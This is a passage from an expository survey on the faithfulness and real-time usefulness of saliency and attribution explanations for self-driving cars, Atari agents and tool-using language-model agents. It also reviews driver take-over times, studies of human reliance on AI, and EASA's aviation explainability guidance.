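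Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary post-hoc methods cannot guarantee both agreement and validity. Gradients may fail on agreement when the change is large, and occlusion may fail on validity. Their language model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in hidden words, so text with a hidden word is normal input for it. A word's score is the directly measured change in the output's logit when that word is hidden, so agreement holds automatically for hiding one word. Occlusion would likewise be valid for an image network trained with hidden patches, though it would still be a post-hoc method.

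Scores that correctly predict the effect of hiding each input alone can fail to predict the effect of hiding two at once. In the earlier example of a car that brakes if either its camera or its radar reports an obstacle, each report gets a score of 0 when both are present. The scores add up to 0, which implies that removing both reports would change nothing, but the car would stop braking.

Measuring agreement in logits also brings back the softmax problem. In the network with $10x_2$ added to both logits, setting the sky's brightness to 0 lowers the braking logit by 10 but leaves the probability of braking unchanged. A score of 10 for the sky would meet the agreement condition exactly, although the sky has no effect on the decision. Measuring agreement in probabilities or differences between logits would fix this.

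In driving, hiding part of an image creates a problem whichever output is being explained. A network trained on images with hidden patches learns to treat a patch as missing information. If a program hides the patch that contains a pedestrian, a cautious policy may keep braking because the image no longer shows whether the road is clear. The pedestrian would then get a low score, even if the car would have kept driving on a visibly empty road. To find out what the car would do without the pedestrian, the program has to replace the patch with realistic empty road, and the network must have been trained on such scenes.

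## Attribution maps for agents that act over time

Unlike an image classifier, a policy partly determines its own inputs, because its actions affect what it observes next. Erasing a pedestrian from one frame shows only what a car would do in that frame. If the car brakes instead of carrying on, it will have a different view of the road a second later, and every further action can widen the difference.

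A simple steering policy shows why this matters for maps. Let $x_t$ be a car's distance from the centre of its lane at time $t$. The policy steers back by $k$ times that distance, so

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k x_t = (1 - k)\,x_t$$

With $k = 0.5$, a car that starts 1 metre off centre is 0.5 metres off after one step and 0.25 metres off after two. With $k = 2.5$, it swings to 1.5 metres off on the other side, then to 2.25 metres off on the original side, and soon leaves the road. In both cases, a faithful map attributes the steering entirely to the lane markings. The two maps would look the same because software usually scales a heat map to give the highest score the brightest colour. The policy with $k = 2.5$ fails because of how its steering changes the next image, but a map covers only the step from image to steering.

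The cause of an action can also lie in an earlier frame. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, and a policy with memory slows the car. A map of the current frame might highlight the van but can't highlight the pedestrian, who is now hidden. Mapping earlier frames too would help, but at 20 frames a second, the last five seconds alone would require 100 maps.

### Shifting and masking the road

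By 2017 the chip-maker NVIDIA was running a saliency map in a test car. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes the map and how NVIDIA tested it. The car's network, PilotNet, learned from human drivers to turn a camera image into a steering command. To make a map, a program averages the activity in each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplies it by that layer's average, and repeats this down to the image. A region stays bright only if it is active in every layer.

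The map's calculation does not use PilotNet's last three layers, which turn these features into steering. Filling those layers with random numbers would leave the map exactly the same. So even when the map highlights sensible features such as lane markings and parked cars, it is not by itself evidence about what controls the steering.

Bojarski and colleagues therefore tested it by shifting parts of 200 images sideways and recording the median change in PilotNet's steering. They selected the highlighted regions, widened them by 30 pixels, and then shifted either those pixels, all the other pixels, or the whole image. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background changed it much less.

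This establishes that the highlighted regions together had far more influence on PilotNet's steering than the rest of the image, which is evidence that the map is faithful. But Bojarski and colleagues do not report how much of the image the widened regions covered, or what happens when random regions of the same size move, so it is hard to tell how precise the map was. They also fed PilotNet single images, with no car responding to its output, so the steering policies with $k = 0.5$ and $k = 2.5$ would both pass this test.

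Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, started from a built-in explanation. Their steering network divides the image into a grid of 200 cells and gives each cell an attention weight. They then filtered the resulting attention map:

1. Scatter 500 random points over the map, with more points where attention is high.
2. Group nearby points, including points in neighbouring frames, into blobs.
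3. Black out one blob at a time and run the network again.
4. Remove every blob whose masking makes no difference.

The filter removed 62% of the blobs on one set of driving videos and 58% on another. Kim and Canny call these blobs spurious because they had no effect on the output, whereas a spurious feature, such as the hospital's time stamp, does affect the output but shouldn't. Most of what the attention map highlighted therefore had no effect when tested directly, although attention did not make the steering less accurate overall.

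The filter may have removed some blobs that mattered because, like the deletion test, it can miss redundant evidence, such as lane markings on both sides of the road. It is also unclear what the filter measures, since Kim and Canny describe it in one place as the effect on the network's output and in another as the loss of accuracy compared with the human driver. If they used accuracy, the filter would remove any blob that misleads the network, which is the kind an engineer most wants to find, because masking it improves the steering. A car driving itself also has no human steering angle to compare with, so only the version based on the output could run live.

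### Atari agents

Video games let researchers study agents over thousands of steps. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They then made blur maps of the agents' play, of the same general kind that took almost a second each in the CARLA driving simulator. The score of location $(i, j)$ at time $t$ is

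$$S(t, i, j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\|^2$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is every frame so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with a blur around $(i, j)$ in the latest frame only, and $\pi_u$ is the list of logits for the possible actions. On an 80-by-80 screen, Greydanus and colleagues blurred every fifth location in each direction, which takes 256 extra runs of the network per map.

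Both choices in the formula limit what the map can show. Blurring only the latest frame leaves the agents' memory of earlier frames unchanged. Logits can also change without changing the action probabilities, as the softmax example showed. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because the maps looked sharper, which is a judgment of plausibility.

The researchers tried to measure the memory's importance separately by shrinking its contents by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary, since any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

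The maps suggested strategies that were hard to see just by watching the agents play. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine that exploited this predictable opponent. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it by changing the opponent's behaviour.

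For their best evidence, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy a strong player while "hint pixels" at the top of the screen revealed the move that player would make. Control agents had random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps revealed the difference in all three games. The maps also helped some non-experts. When 31 students watched a pair of Breakout agents, the number who picked the control agent as the more robust one rose from 11 without maps to 18 with them. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so part of the gain may come from a second look.

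### From readings to experiments

In the hint-pixel test, the maps only had to show where the agent was getting its information. The claim about Pong also requires inferring a strategy from a bright region. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check such claims. They searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about game-playing agents. Forty of these tried to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further experiment, and one of those experiments just collected more maps from more games. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

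Atrey and colleagues rewrote claims in a standard form that an experiment can contradict: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which causes a certain behaviour. They then tested three claims on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar. In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player must cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies.

The tests used ToyBox, a rebuilt set of Atari games in which researchers can set the state of the game directly. If a researcher moves the bricks, the game draws a normal picture of the new position, whereas the blurring used to make a blur map changes only pixels and produces pictures the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues repeated the tests with gradient maps, blur maps and maps that mask whole objects.

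| Claim read off the maps | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent recognises a half-finished tunnel through the bricks and aims for it | Move the bricks sideways, in some tests with the ball and paddle | The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset the score, randomise it, freeze it or count it down | Play got worse by varying amounts, while the score stayed about as salient as before |
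| The Amidar agent recognises nearby enemies and so avoids them | Move enemies closer or further away | Distance made almost no difference to how salient they were |

None of the three claims held up as stated, but they failed in different ways. In Breakout, the map may have been faithful to an agent that responds to a tunnel in one place and not in another. The reader would then be wrong to infer that the network had learned a general concept of "tunnel" when it had learned something about a location. Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency of the moved tunnel but not whether the agent still aimed at it, so the result does not show how the agent played.

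The score test is a bigger problem for real-time use. The maps correctly marked the score as important, because altering it harmed the agent's play, typically by getting it killed early. But the change in saliency was only weakly related to the change in reward. With object maps, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and all but one were statistically unreliable. Someone monitoring the score's saliency would have had little warning that the agent was in trouble.

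Atrey and colleagues reject the claim about enemies partly because they see no correlation between distance and saliency in ordinary play. But in their own figures, one of the five enemies had a correlation of −0.275, which is in the direction the claim predicts and far too strong to be chance over 1,000 frames. When they moved that enemy themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.028. Something else that varied with distance was presumably responsible for the original correlation, and watching more games would not have revealed that.

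Three failures out of three do not give a reliable failure rate, because Atrey and colleagues chose claims about unusual, interesting or popular behaviour instead of sampling from the 46. Their agents also had no memory, unlike the ones Greydanus and colleagues studied. The result does support the verdict of Atrey and colleagues that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and not an explanatory one. A map can suggest what to test, but testing it requires changing the game. An engineer with a simulator can do that in an afternoon, while a passenger with three seconds has to rely on the untested suggestion.

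Driving simulators allow the same kind of test. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that runs such tests to answer users' questions. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, a language model chooses an intervention, such as removing another vehicle or making the car stay in its lane, and a simulator plays out what would have happened. The model reads the result and either chooses another intervention or writes an answer. In one example, the car changed lanes because another vehicle had earlier moved into its path and slowed it down. A heat map of a single frame could not have shown that sequence of events. Unlike hiding part of an image, removing a vehicle in the simulator leaves a realistic empty road.

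AXIS improved the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% over the alternatives with all five language models tested, across ten driving scenarios. With four of the models, it also made predictions of the car's goal 23% more accurate. But the evaluator was another language model, so nobody yet knows whether people would benefit as much. The answers also depend on the simulator's accuracy. Because AXIS needs several rounds of simulation and writing, it is better suited to answering questions after a manoeuvre than to supporting a decision during it.

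### Braking because the brake light is on

A policy's saliency map can pass a faithfulness test and still leave a dangerous mistake hard to recognise. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human. Its camera images show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on.

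This can work well in training. Suppose the driver in a 1,000-frame recording brakes five times for 20 frames each, and the light lags one frame behind the brake. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on starts and stops one frame late each time, so it makes 10 errors and agrees with the driver on 99% of the frames. But when the policy drives, the light starts off and comes on only after the car brakes, so the policy never brakes.

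The problem is the difference between seeing the light on and switching it on:

$$P(\text{driver brakes} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{driver brakes} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.10$$

The symbol $do$ means somebody sets the light by hand. The driver is braking in 95 of the 100 frames with the light on. But forcing the light on would not affect the driver, who would still brake in only 100 of the 1,000 frames. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause that makes the expert brake and turns on the light.

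A faithful attribution map of the policy would correctly give the light all the credit. Finding the mistake requires comparing the policy with what the human driver would do, which cannot be computed from the policy alone.

In this example, an engineer might well become suspicious, because a bright spot on the dashboard looks odd. The map is less useful when a pedestrian is in the road and the light is off, because it then has to highlight an unlit lamp. As the watermark tests showed, attribution methods often miss the influence of an absent feature.

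Realistic cases are harder to spot. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained two driving policies in the game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one received the car's recent path as an input.

| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
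| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information copied the recordings better but drove worse. Collision counts varied a lot between runs, but this policy did worse on every measure of driving. De Haan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the policy was using its past path as a clue to what the human had just been doing. A faithful map of such a policy would highlight the recent path, and most people would find this sensible because good drivers take their own movement into account.

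They also reproduced the effect in Atari games by printing the agent's previous action as a small number on the screen. In Pong, the agent then had lower error on recorded play but earned less reward when it played for itself. A map that highlighted this number would look much like one that highlighted the hint pixels. Yet the agents with hint pixels played at or above human level, because a strong player kept supplying the hints. The number came from the agent itself, so relying on it meant repeating its own mistakes. Whether a highlighted input is harmless therefore depends on where it comes from while the agent is acting, which the map does not show.

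The solution de Haan and colleagues propose is to try out different sets of causes. They train one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

Here $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which of the $n$ inputs the policy may use, and $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. There are $2^n$ such lists, over a billion if $n = 30$, so testing them all is impractical. The method instead runs some of the policies and collects their rewards, or asks the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most. A simple linear model then estimates which inputs help, and the search moves towards lists that include them. De Haan and colleagues report that this method asks the expert orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert as the agent learns. A more recent remedy, *GABRIL*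 (2025), uses records of where people look to guide training.

### Agents that plan and call tools

A language-model agent also reads the results of its own past actions. At each step it takes in its instructions and everything that has happened so far, then writes its next move, which is often a call to a tool such as a flight database. The tool's reply becomes part of what it reads next. A whole run is a sequence

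$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, o_0, s_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, s_T)$$

of states $s$, actions $a$ and observations $o$.

An agent might misread a date at step 3, note down the wrong booking number, and cancel the wrong flight at step 9. A faithful map of step 9 would highlight the booking number in the notes, but the agent made its mistake six steps earlier. Gradients cannot trace the error back if the path runs through a database, because the database is not part of the network. VTRACE, which adds up indirect paths through a model's reasoning, cannot do so either, because it works only within a single response. An engineer would have to follow the log back to step 3 and could then make a map of that step.

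*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that interpretability methods built for static models fall short when decisions build on one another. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experimental comparison. Both groups are largely based at the Vector Institute in Toronto.

Chaduvula and colleagues first applied attribution to a simple classifier that sorts job adverts into IT and non-IT. When they altered the adverts slightly, the ranking of important words stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation measures stability, not faithfulness, since a method that always returned the same ranking would score 1.

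They then collected runs of two agents built on OpenAI models from 2025. One used o4-mini to handle 50 airline customer-service tasks from the TAU-bench benchmark, and the other used GPT-4.1 to attempt 33 web tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 read the record of each run, without information on whether the run had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the task's state.

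The main finding is that losing track was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones and cut the chance of success by 49%. Both figures come from the airline tasks alone. The percentages behind them fit only these counts:

| Airline runs | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for losing track | 10 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 25 |

The ratio is correct because 10 out of 19 is 2.7 times 6 out of 31. The 49% is a relative drop, from 73.5% success without the flag to 37.5% with it, or 36 percentage points. But the counts imply 31 successes and 19 failures, while the paper's table of overall results gives 28 and 22. The table also lists 2 successes in 33 web tasks, which is 6%, but gives the accuracy as 17.39%. The benchmark may give partial credit, but the paper does not explain the difference.

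The evidence is also weaker than the headline suggests. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the flag had nothing to do with failure. This was the largest difference among six kinds of problem on the airline tasks, so the result is less convincing than it would be for a single planned comparison. On the web tasks, the flag was slightly more common in successful runs, but this means little because only two runs succeeded. The phrase "cut the chance of success" suggests a cause, but Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly supports correlations.

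A more serious weakness is that they never applied attribution to the agents themselves. They turned each airline run into six yes-or-no flags, trained a small model to predict success from those flags, and used SHAP to explain the small model. SHAP ranked failure to follow the user's intent as the most important flag and losing track as the second. They conclude that attribution can summarise what tends to go wrong but cannot locate the fault in a particular run. Their test could hardly have located one, because the six flags don't record when anything happened.

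They also did not check whether GPT-5's flags located the faults correctly. GPT-5 flagged poor recovery from errors in 68% of the failed airline runs and 68% of the successful ones, so that flag would not help tell them apart. A fairer comparison would be to plant a known error at a known step, such as a wrong date in a database reply, and measure how often an engineer finds it using the log alone, attribution at each step, or both.

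## Whether a person can use an explanation in the time available

A driver who receives a faithful explanation still has to notice it, read it, judge what it means and act. Even with no explanation to read, the operator in Tempe took about a second from looking up to starting to steer.

### From the warning to the brake

Take-over time runs from the moment a car asks the driver to take control, or a hazard appears, until the driver first brakes or steers. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been holding a device or looking at another task. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. A heat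 map on a dashboard is purely visual, and the driver has to look away from the road to read it.

Average take-over times also don't show how long the slowest drivers need. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that take-over times varied more where the average was longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), drivers took control without any emergency, and some needed less than 2 seconds while others needed more than 25. Take-over time also covers only the period up to the driver's first movement, which may be the wrong one.

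Consider a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when it warns the driver of an obstacle. If the driver reads a message before responding, the stopping distance is

$$d = v\,(T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{take-over}}) + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $b$ is the braking rate, here 8 metres per second squared. The message could be the one that Atakishiyev and colleagues imagined, "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", which has seven words. Brysbaert's review *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) puts the average for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about four a second.

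| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Read seven words | 1.8 s | 53 m |
| Take over | 2.7 s | 82 m |
| Brake to a stop | 3.8 s | 56 m |

The car stops after 138 metres if the driver brakes without reading the message, and after 191 metres if the driver reads it first. If the obstacle is 138 metres away, a driver who reads first will hit it at about 29 metres per second, almost full speed.

A sensible driver would brake before reading an explanation. A good written message might save some of the time spent judging the situation, but it helps in an emergency only if it saves more time than it takes to read or leads to a better manoeuvre. A driver may take in a heat map faster because it has no words, but then has to work out whether the highlighted region reveals a mistake.

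Planned handovers leave more time. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to bring itself to a stop. That is enough time to read a short reason, though a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in 10 seconds. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself.

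### Heat maps and human judgement

Even people with plenty of time do not reliably make better judgements with heat maps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested 320 lay people and 11 experts in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*. Participants judged whether a network's label for a photograph was right. Heat maps helped them no more than similar pictures from the training data did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heat maps did worse than the network alone.

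The same study found that automatic scores for heat maps correlated poorly with how well people did when using the maps. So a map that scores well on a deletion test may not help the person who sees it.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, on nearly 1,000 people. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible labels and had to pick the right one. The explanations did not differ enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. They also made people more inclined to trust the model even when it was wrong, which is when an operator should intervene.

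The results are better when people use maps to learn about a model over many examples. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues asked participants to study a classifier's decisions and then predict its output on new images. Heat maps helped participants discover that a classifier relied on a biased cue, but did not help them understand failures on ImageNet. Greydanus and colleagues also had some success when students used maps to compare two Atari agents. In both studies, the maps helped people form a general view of a model, but a driver has to decide whether the model is wrong at that moment.

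All these experiments used still images or games, and the participants were not responsible for a moving vehicle. Trained operators who see the same kind of map every day might learn to read it better. But they would have to read it in less time than the participants had, while doing another job.

### Advice in a hurry

An explanation usually comes with a recommendation, and people under pressure can save time by accepting the recommendation without checking it. This is sensible if the recommendations are usually right, but the explanation then has to help people identify the wrong ones.

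Suppose a person receives advice that is right with probability $p$. They reject right advice with probability $s$ and wrong advice with probability $r$, and when they reject it, their own answer is right with probability $c$. Their overall accuracy is

$$A = p(1-s) + c\,\big[ps + (1-p)r\big]$$

With $p = 0.9$, a person who accepts all the advice is right 90% of the time. Suppose an explanation leads them to reject half of the wrong advice ($r = 0.5$) and a tenth of the right advice ($s = 0.1$). If they have time to find the right answer themselves in 80% of the cases where they reject the advice, their accuracy rises to 92%. If haste reduces that 80% to 50%, their accuracy falls to 88%, which is worse than accepting everything. The break-even point is 64%. An explanation that improves accuracy when people have enough time can therefore reduce it when they are rushed, even if it exposes errors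 equally well in both cases.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had participants solve logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance, sometimes under time pressure. Time pressure changed how people used the assistance and which kind served them best. The results also depended on whether a person tended to over-rely on the AI, accepting its advice even when it was wrong. A design that works well in an unhurried study may therefore work badly in an emergency or for a different operator. Because logic puzzles are very different from driving, the experiment doesn't show how much time pressure would matter in a car.

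Professionals can also rely too much on AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on legal penalties for failures of oversight, cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who used MRI scans to diagnose torn knee ligaments. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% were due to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily. The study did not test the effect of time pressure.

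Explanations do not necessarily stop people from over-relying on an AI. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reduced over-reliance with designs that force people to think, for example by making them decide before seeing the AI's answer. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Such designs also take time, which a driver facing an obstacle does not have.

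### What drivers gain from being told why

Short spoken reasons have a better record than heat maps. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues used a driving simulator in which the car sometimes braked by itself. Before braking, it told the driver what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both or neither. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the message. Those who heard both drove most safely but felt more negatively about the experience.

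So a carmaker that chose between these messages by asking customers which they preferred would not have picked the safest one.

"Obstacle ahead" takes about a second to say and leaves the driver's eyes free. But it describes the road rather than the software's reasoning, so a conventional hazard warning might have helped just as much. The experiment therefore supports giving drivers timely hazard information, but it is weak evidence that explaining how a model reached its decision helps them.

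Other studies mainly measured how passengers felt. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues had 32 people ride in a simulated self-driving car. People trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than afterwards, but the explanations did not reliably reduce their anxiety or mental workload. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2025), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues gave 232 people explanations with and without errors. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their opinion of its driving, even though the driving was identical.

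That reaction may be reasonable, because a car that describes the road wrongly might also perceive it wrongly. But it might be a mistake if a separate program wrote the explanation, as Video-LLaVA did for Atakishiyev and colleagues. A passenger could then press the emergency stop because the commentary was wrong, even though the car was driving well. Neither study shows that explanations lead passengers to intervene at the right moments.

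In some newer designs, the software decides whether a person has time to respond. Nadiri, Cina and Rad (2026), in *DriveMCP*, present a driver assistant that estimates the risk and then either speaks to the driver or intervenes. It stores each reading of a speed-limit sign with a confidence level. If the confidence is low, it advises the driver to slow down and looks up which limit applies. For the altered 35-mph sign, this advice would be more useful than a heat map, provided the system's confidence in its reading was low. The assistant also logs the traffic rules and observations behind its advice so engineers can examine them after the drive. Nadiri and colleagues report fewer traffic violations than with simpler assistants, and advice in under a second. However, they tested it in the CARLA simulator, and the reported delay doesn't include the time a real driver would need to respond.

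### The aviation regulator's scheme

Aviation has the most detailed official guidance on when to explain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published it in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is not law, but developers can use it to see what EASA is likely to expect when they apply for approval. It defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information at the right level of detail and at the right moment.

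EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by who needs it. *Development and post-operations explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need to connect inputs with outputs, find bias and discover where a model stops working. *Operational explainability* is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users, who need to understand what the system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. EASA groups development with post-operations because both sets of users want a detailed view of the system's inner workings, but *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) separates them and so lists three kinds.

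Saliency maps appear in the guidance as an example of a method for the first kind. Developers may use the same methods for operational explanations, but the result must then have five attributes:

- **Understandability:** the explanation is clear and unambiguous to the person doing the task.
- **Relevance:** the user can tell from it whether the system's decision is appropriate.
- **Level of abstraction:** the amount of detail suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system.
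- **Timeliness:** it comes when the user needs it, with more detail on request.
- **Validity:** the explanation is correct for the output concerned.

Relevance would be hard to achieve with a heat map. EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might cover the system's goal, its usual way of reasoning, the trade-offs it made, the sources of its data and the parts of the situation it considered. A heat map covers only the last of these, and only by showing where they are. Validity is even harder to achieve. EASA suggests ways to achieve the other four attributes but none for validity, and many attribution methods failed the tests of validity described earlier.

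#### Timeliness and cognitive cost

EASA divides timing into four periods:

| When | What the user should get |
|---|---|
| Before the operation | Training in how the system works, so that users can later interpret its behaviour themselves |
| Before an action | Anything that will affect the operation, such as a warning that the system is about to lower the landing gear |
| During an action | Information about strategy, especially if it has long-term effects |
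| After an action | Explanations of time-critical events, answers to questions and updates on the situation |

Training can explain a system's weaknesses to its operators in advance, when they have no deadline. A pilot who already knows that a system becomes unreliable in fog needs only the word "fog" during the flight. The same could work for a safety driver who has studied a car's typical errors, perhaps using heat maps.

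EASA says that a user in a time-critical situation does not need a real-time explanation and would not benefit from one. But in its guidance on detail, it asks for concise explanations in "more time-critical situations". The two passages are compatible if "time-critical" is a matter of degree. A pilot with 20 seconds left may be able to use a short reason, but an instruction is better when only three seconds remain.

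TCAS II, an older system that warns airliners of possible mid-air collisions, informs pilots about the situation before it tells them what to do. It first shows them the other aircraft and announces "Traffic", typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the danger grows, it gives an order such as "Climb, climb" without a reason. The earlier warning prepares pilots to understand this order, and the system's designers assumed that they would respond within five seconds.

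EASA also asks developers to weigh the detail in an explanation against the mental effort needed to process it. A long explanation may give a pilot a better understanding, but it can be overwhelming in a critical situation. A very short one may leave the pilot unsure what the system is doing. The right level of detail depends on the person too. A novice may need more than an expert, and someone who distrusts the system may want more than someone who trusts it. Developers can set the level in advance, let users adjust it, or have the system adapt it to the situation.

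The best explanation is not necessarily the one that creates the most trust. EASA points out that a warning about a malfunction will not increase trust in the system. Such a warning may still be the most useful explanation a pilot receives that day.

#### What each level of autonomy requires

EASA's levels describe how authority is divided between the human and the machine. They differ from the levels used for cars, so a Level 3 aircraft system is not equivalent to a Level 3 car.

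| Level | Role of the system | Example | Explanation needed during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the person perceives | Better display of nearby traffic | No more than for existing systems |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Suggests where to divert a flight | Enough to support the person's decision |
| 2A | Cooperates, and may act under full human oversight | Configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate, balanced against cognitive cost |
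| 2B | Collaborates and shares strategies | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue about a shared goal, balanced against cognitive cost |
| 3A | Acts independently, but a person can override it | One person on the ground manages several drones | Enough for the person to override it when needed |
| 3B | Acts with no end user | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

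The need for explanations therefore grows as the system gains authority, then disappears when no one is left to receive them. Level 3A is the difficult case because the supervisor does not watch continuously. An alert may arrive when they know little about the situation, and they may have only seconds to understand it. EASA asks for the "appropriate level of explanation" without specifying how much that is.

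The entry for Level 3B applies only to operation. EASA expects development and post-operations explainability to be necessary at every level. An investigator might still need to explain a fully autonomous aircraft's crash, even though the aircraft would need no heat map on board.

#### Data recording

To make such explanations possible, EASA asks developers to provide a way to record what the system does and how it interacts with its users. Recording should begin automatically by the time the system starts operating and continue until it stops.

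The organisation that operates the system, such as an airline, uses recorded data to check that operations are safe and that corrective measures work. The developer uses the data to look for unexpected behaviour, which can arise when conditions in service drift from those assumed in training. For both purposes, the data must show what went wrong, when and how badly, and let an analyst reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs.

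The third use is official accident investigation, where investigators must also be able to tell from the records whether communication between the system and its user had broken down. This may require voice recordings or images of what the user did. An aircraft has to store the data in crashworthy memory that keeps it for long periods without power, and investigators must be able to find and read that memory.

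EASA separately wants systems to monitor whether their inputs are within the range they were designed for, whether their outputs are within the expected limits, and how confident they are. The results go into the record too, but they can also matter immediately, since EASA wants users to learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. A pilot can be trained to respond to a short warning such as "Outside the conditions it was designed for" without knowing which pixels caused it.

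None of these duties requires the aircraft to compute a heat map during the flight. Investigators can compute one later, with as many passes through the model as they like, if they have the original inputs and the exact version of the model.

### Where people do have time

Some decisions allow minutes instead of seconds. A pilot who has to divert to another airport can compare fuel, weather and runway length before accepting a suggestion. A passenger can consider a suggested change of route in much the same way. When people have this much time to read an explanation, its usefulness depends mainly on whether it is accurate and relevant.

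Air traffic control includes both hurried and unhurried decisions. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, describe an assistant for the control tower at Alicante, a Spanish airport with a single runway. The assistant proposes the order in which aircraft should land and take off. The designers gave each level of explanation a target reading time:

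| Information | Target reading time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds | Before or during operations |
| New sequence and the main reason for it | Under 10 seconds | During operations |
| All the data behind the change | Under 1 minute | During operations |
| Log of all changes | 1 to 5 minutes | Afterwards |

The controllers consulted wanted to choose how much detail to see. At busy times they might need only the sequence and a brief reason, and could look at the rest when traffic was lighter. Even the second level of explanation would be far too slow for a driver in an emergency, since a car on a motorway covers 300 metres in 10 seconds.

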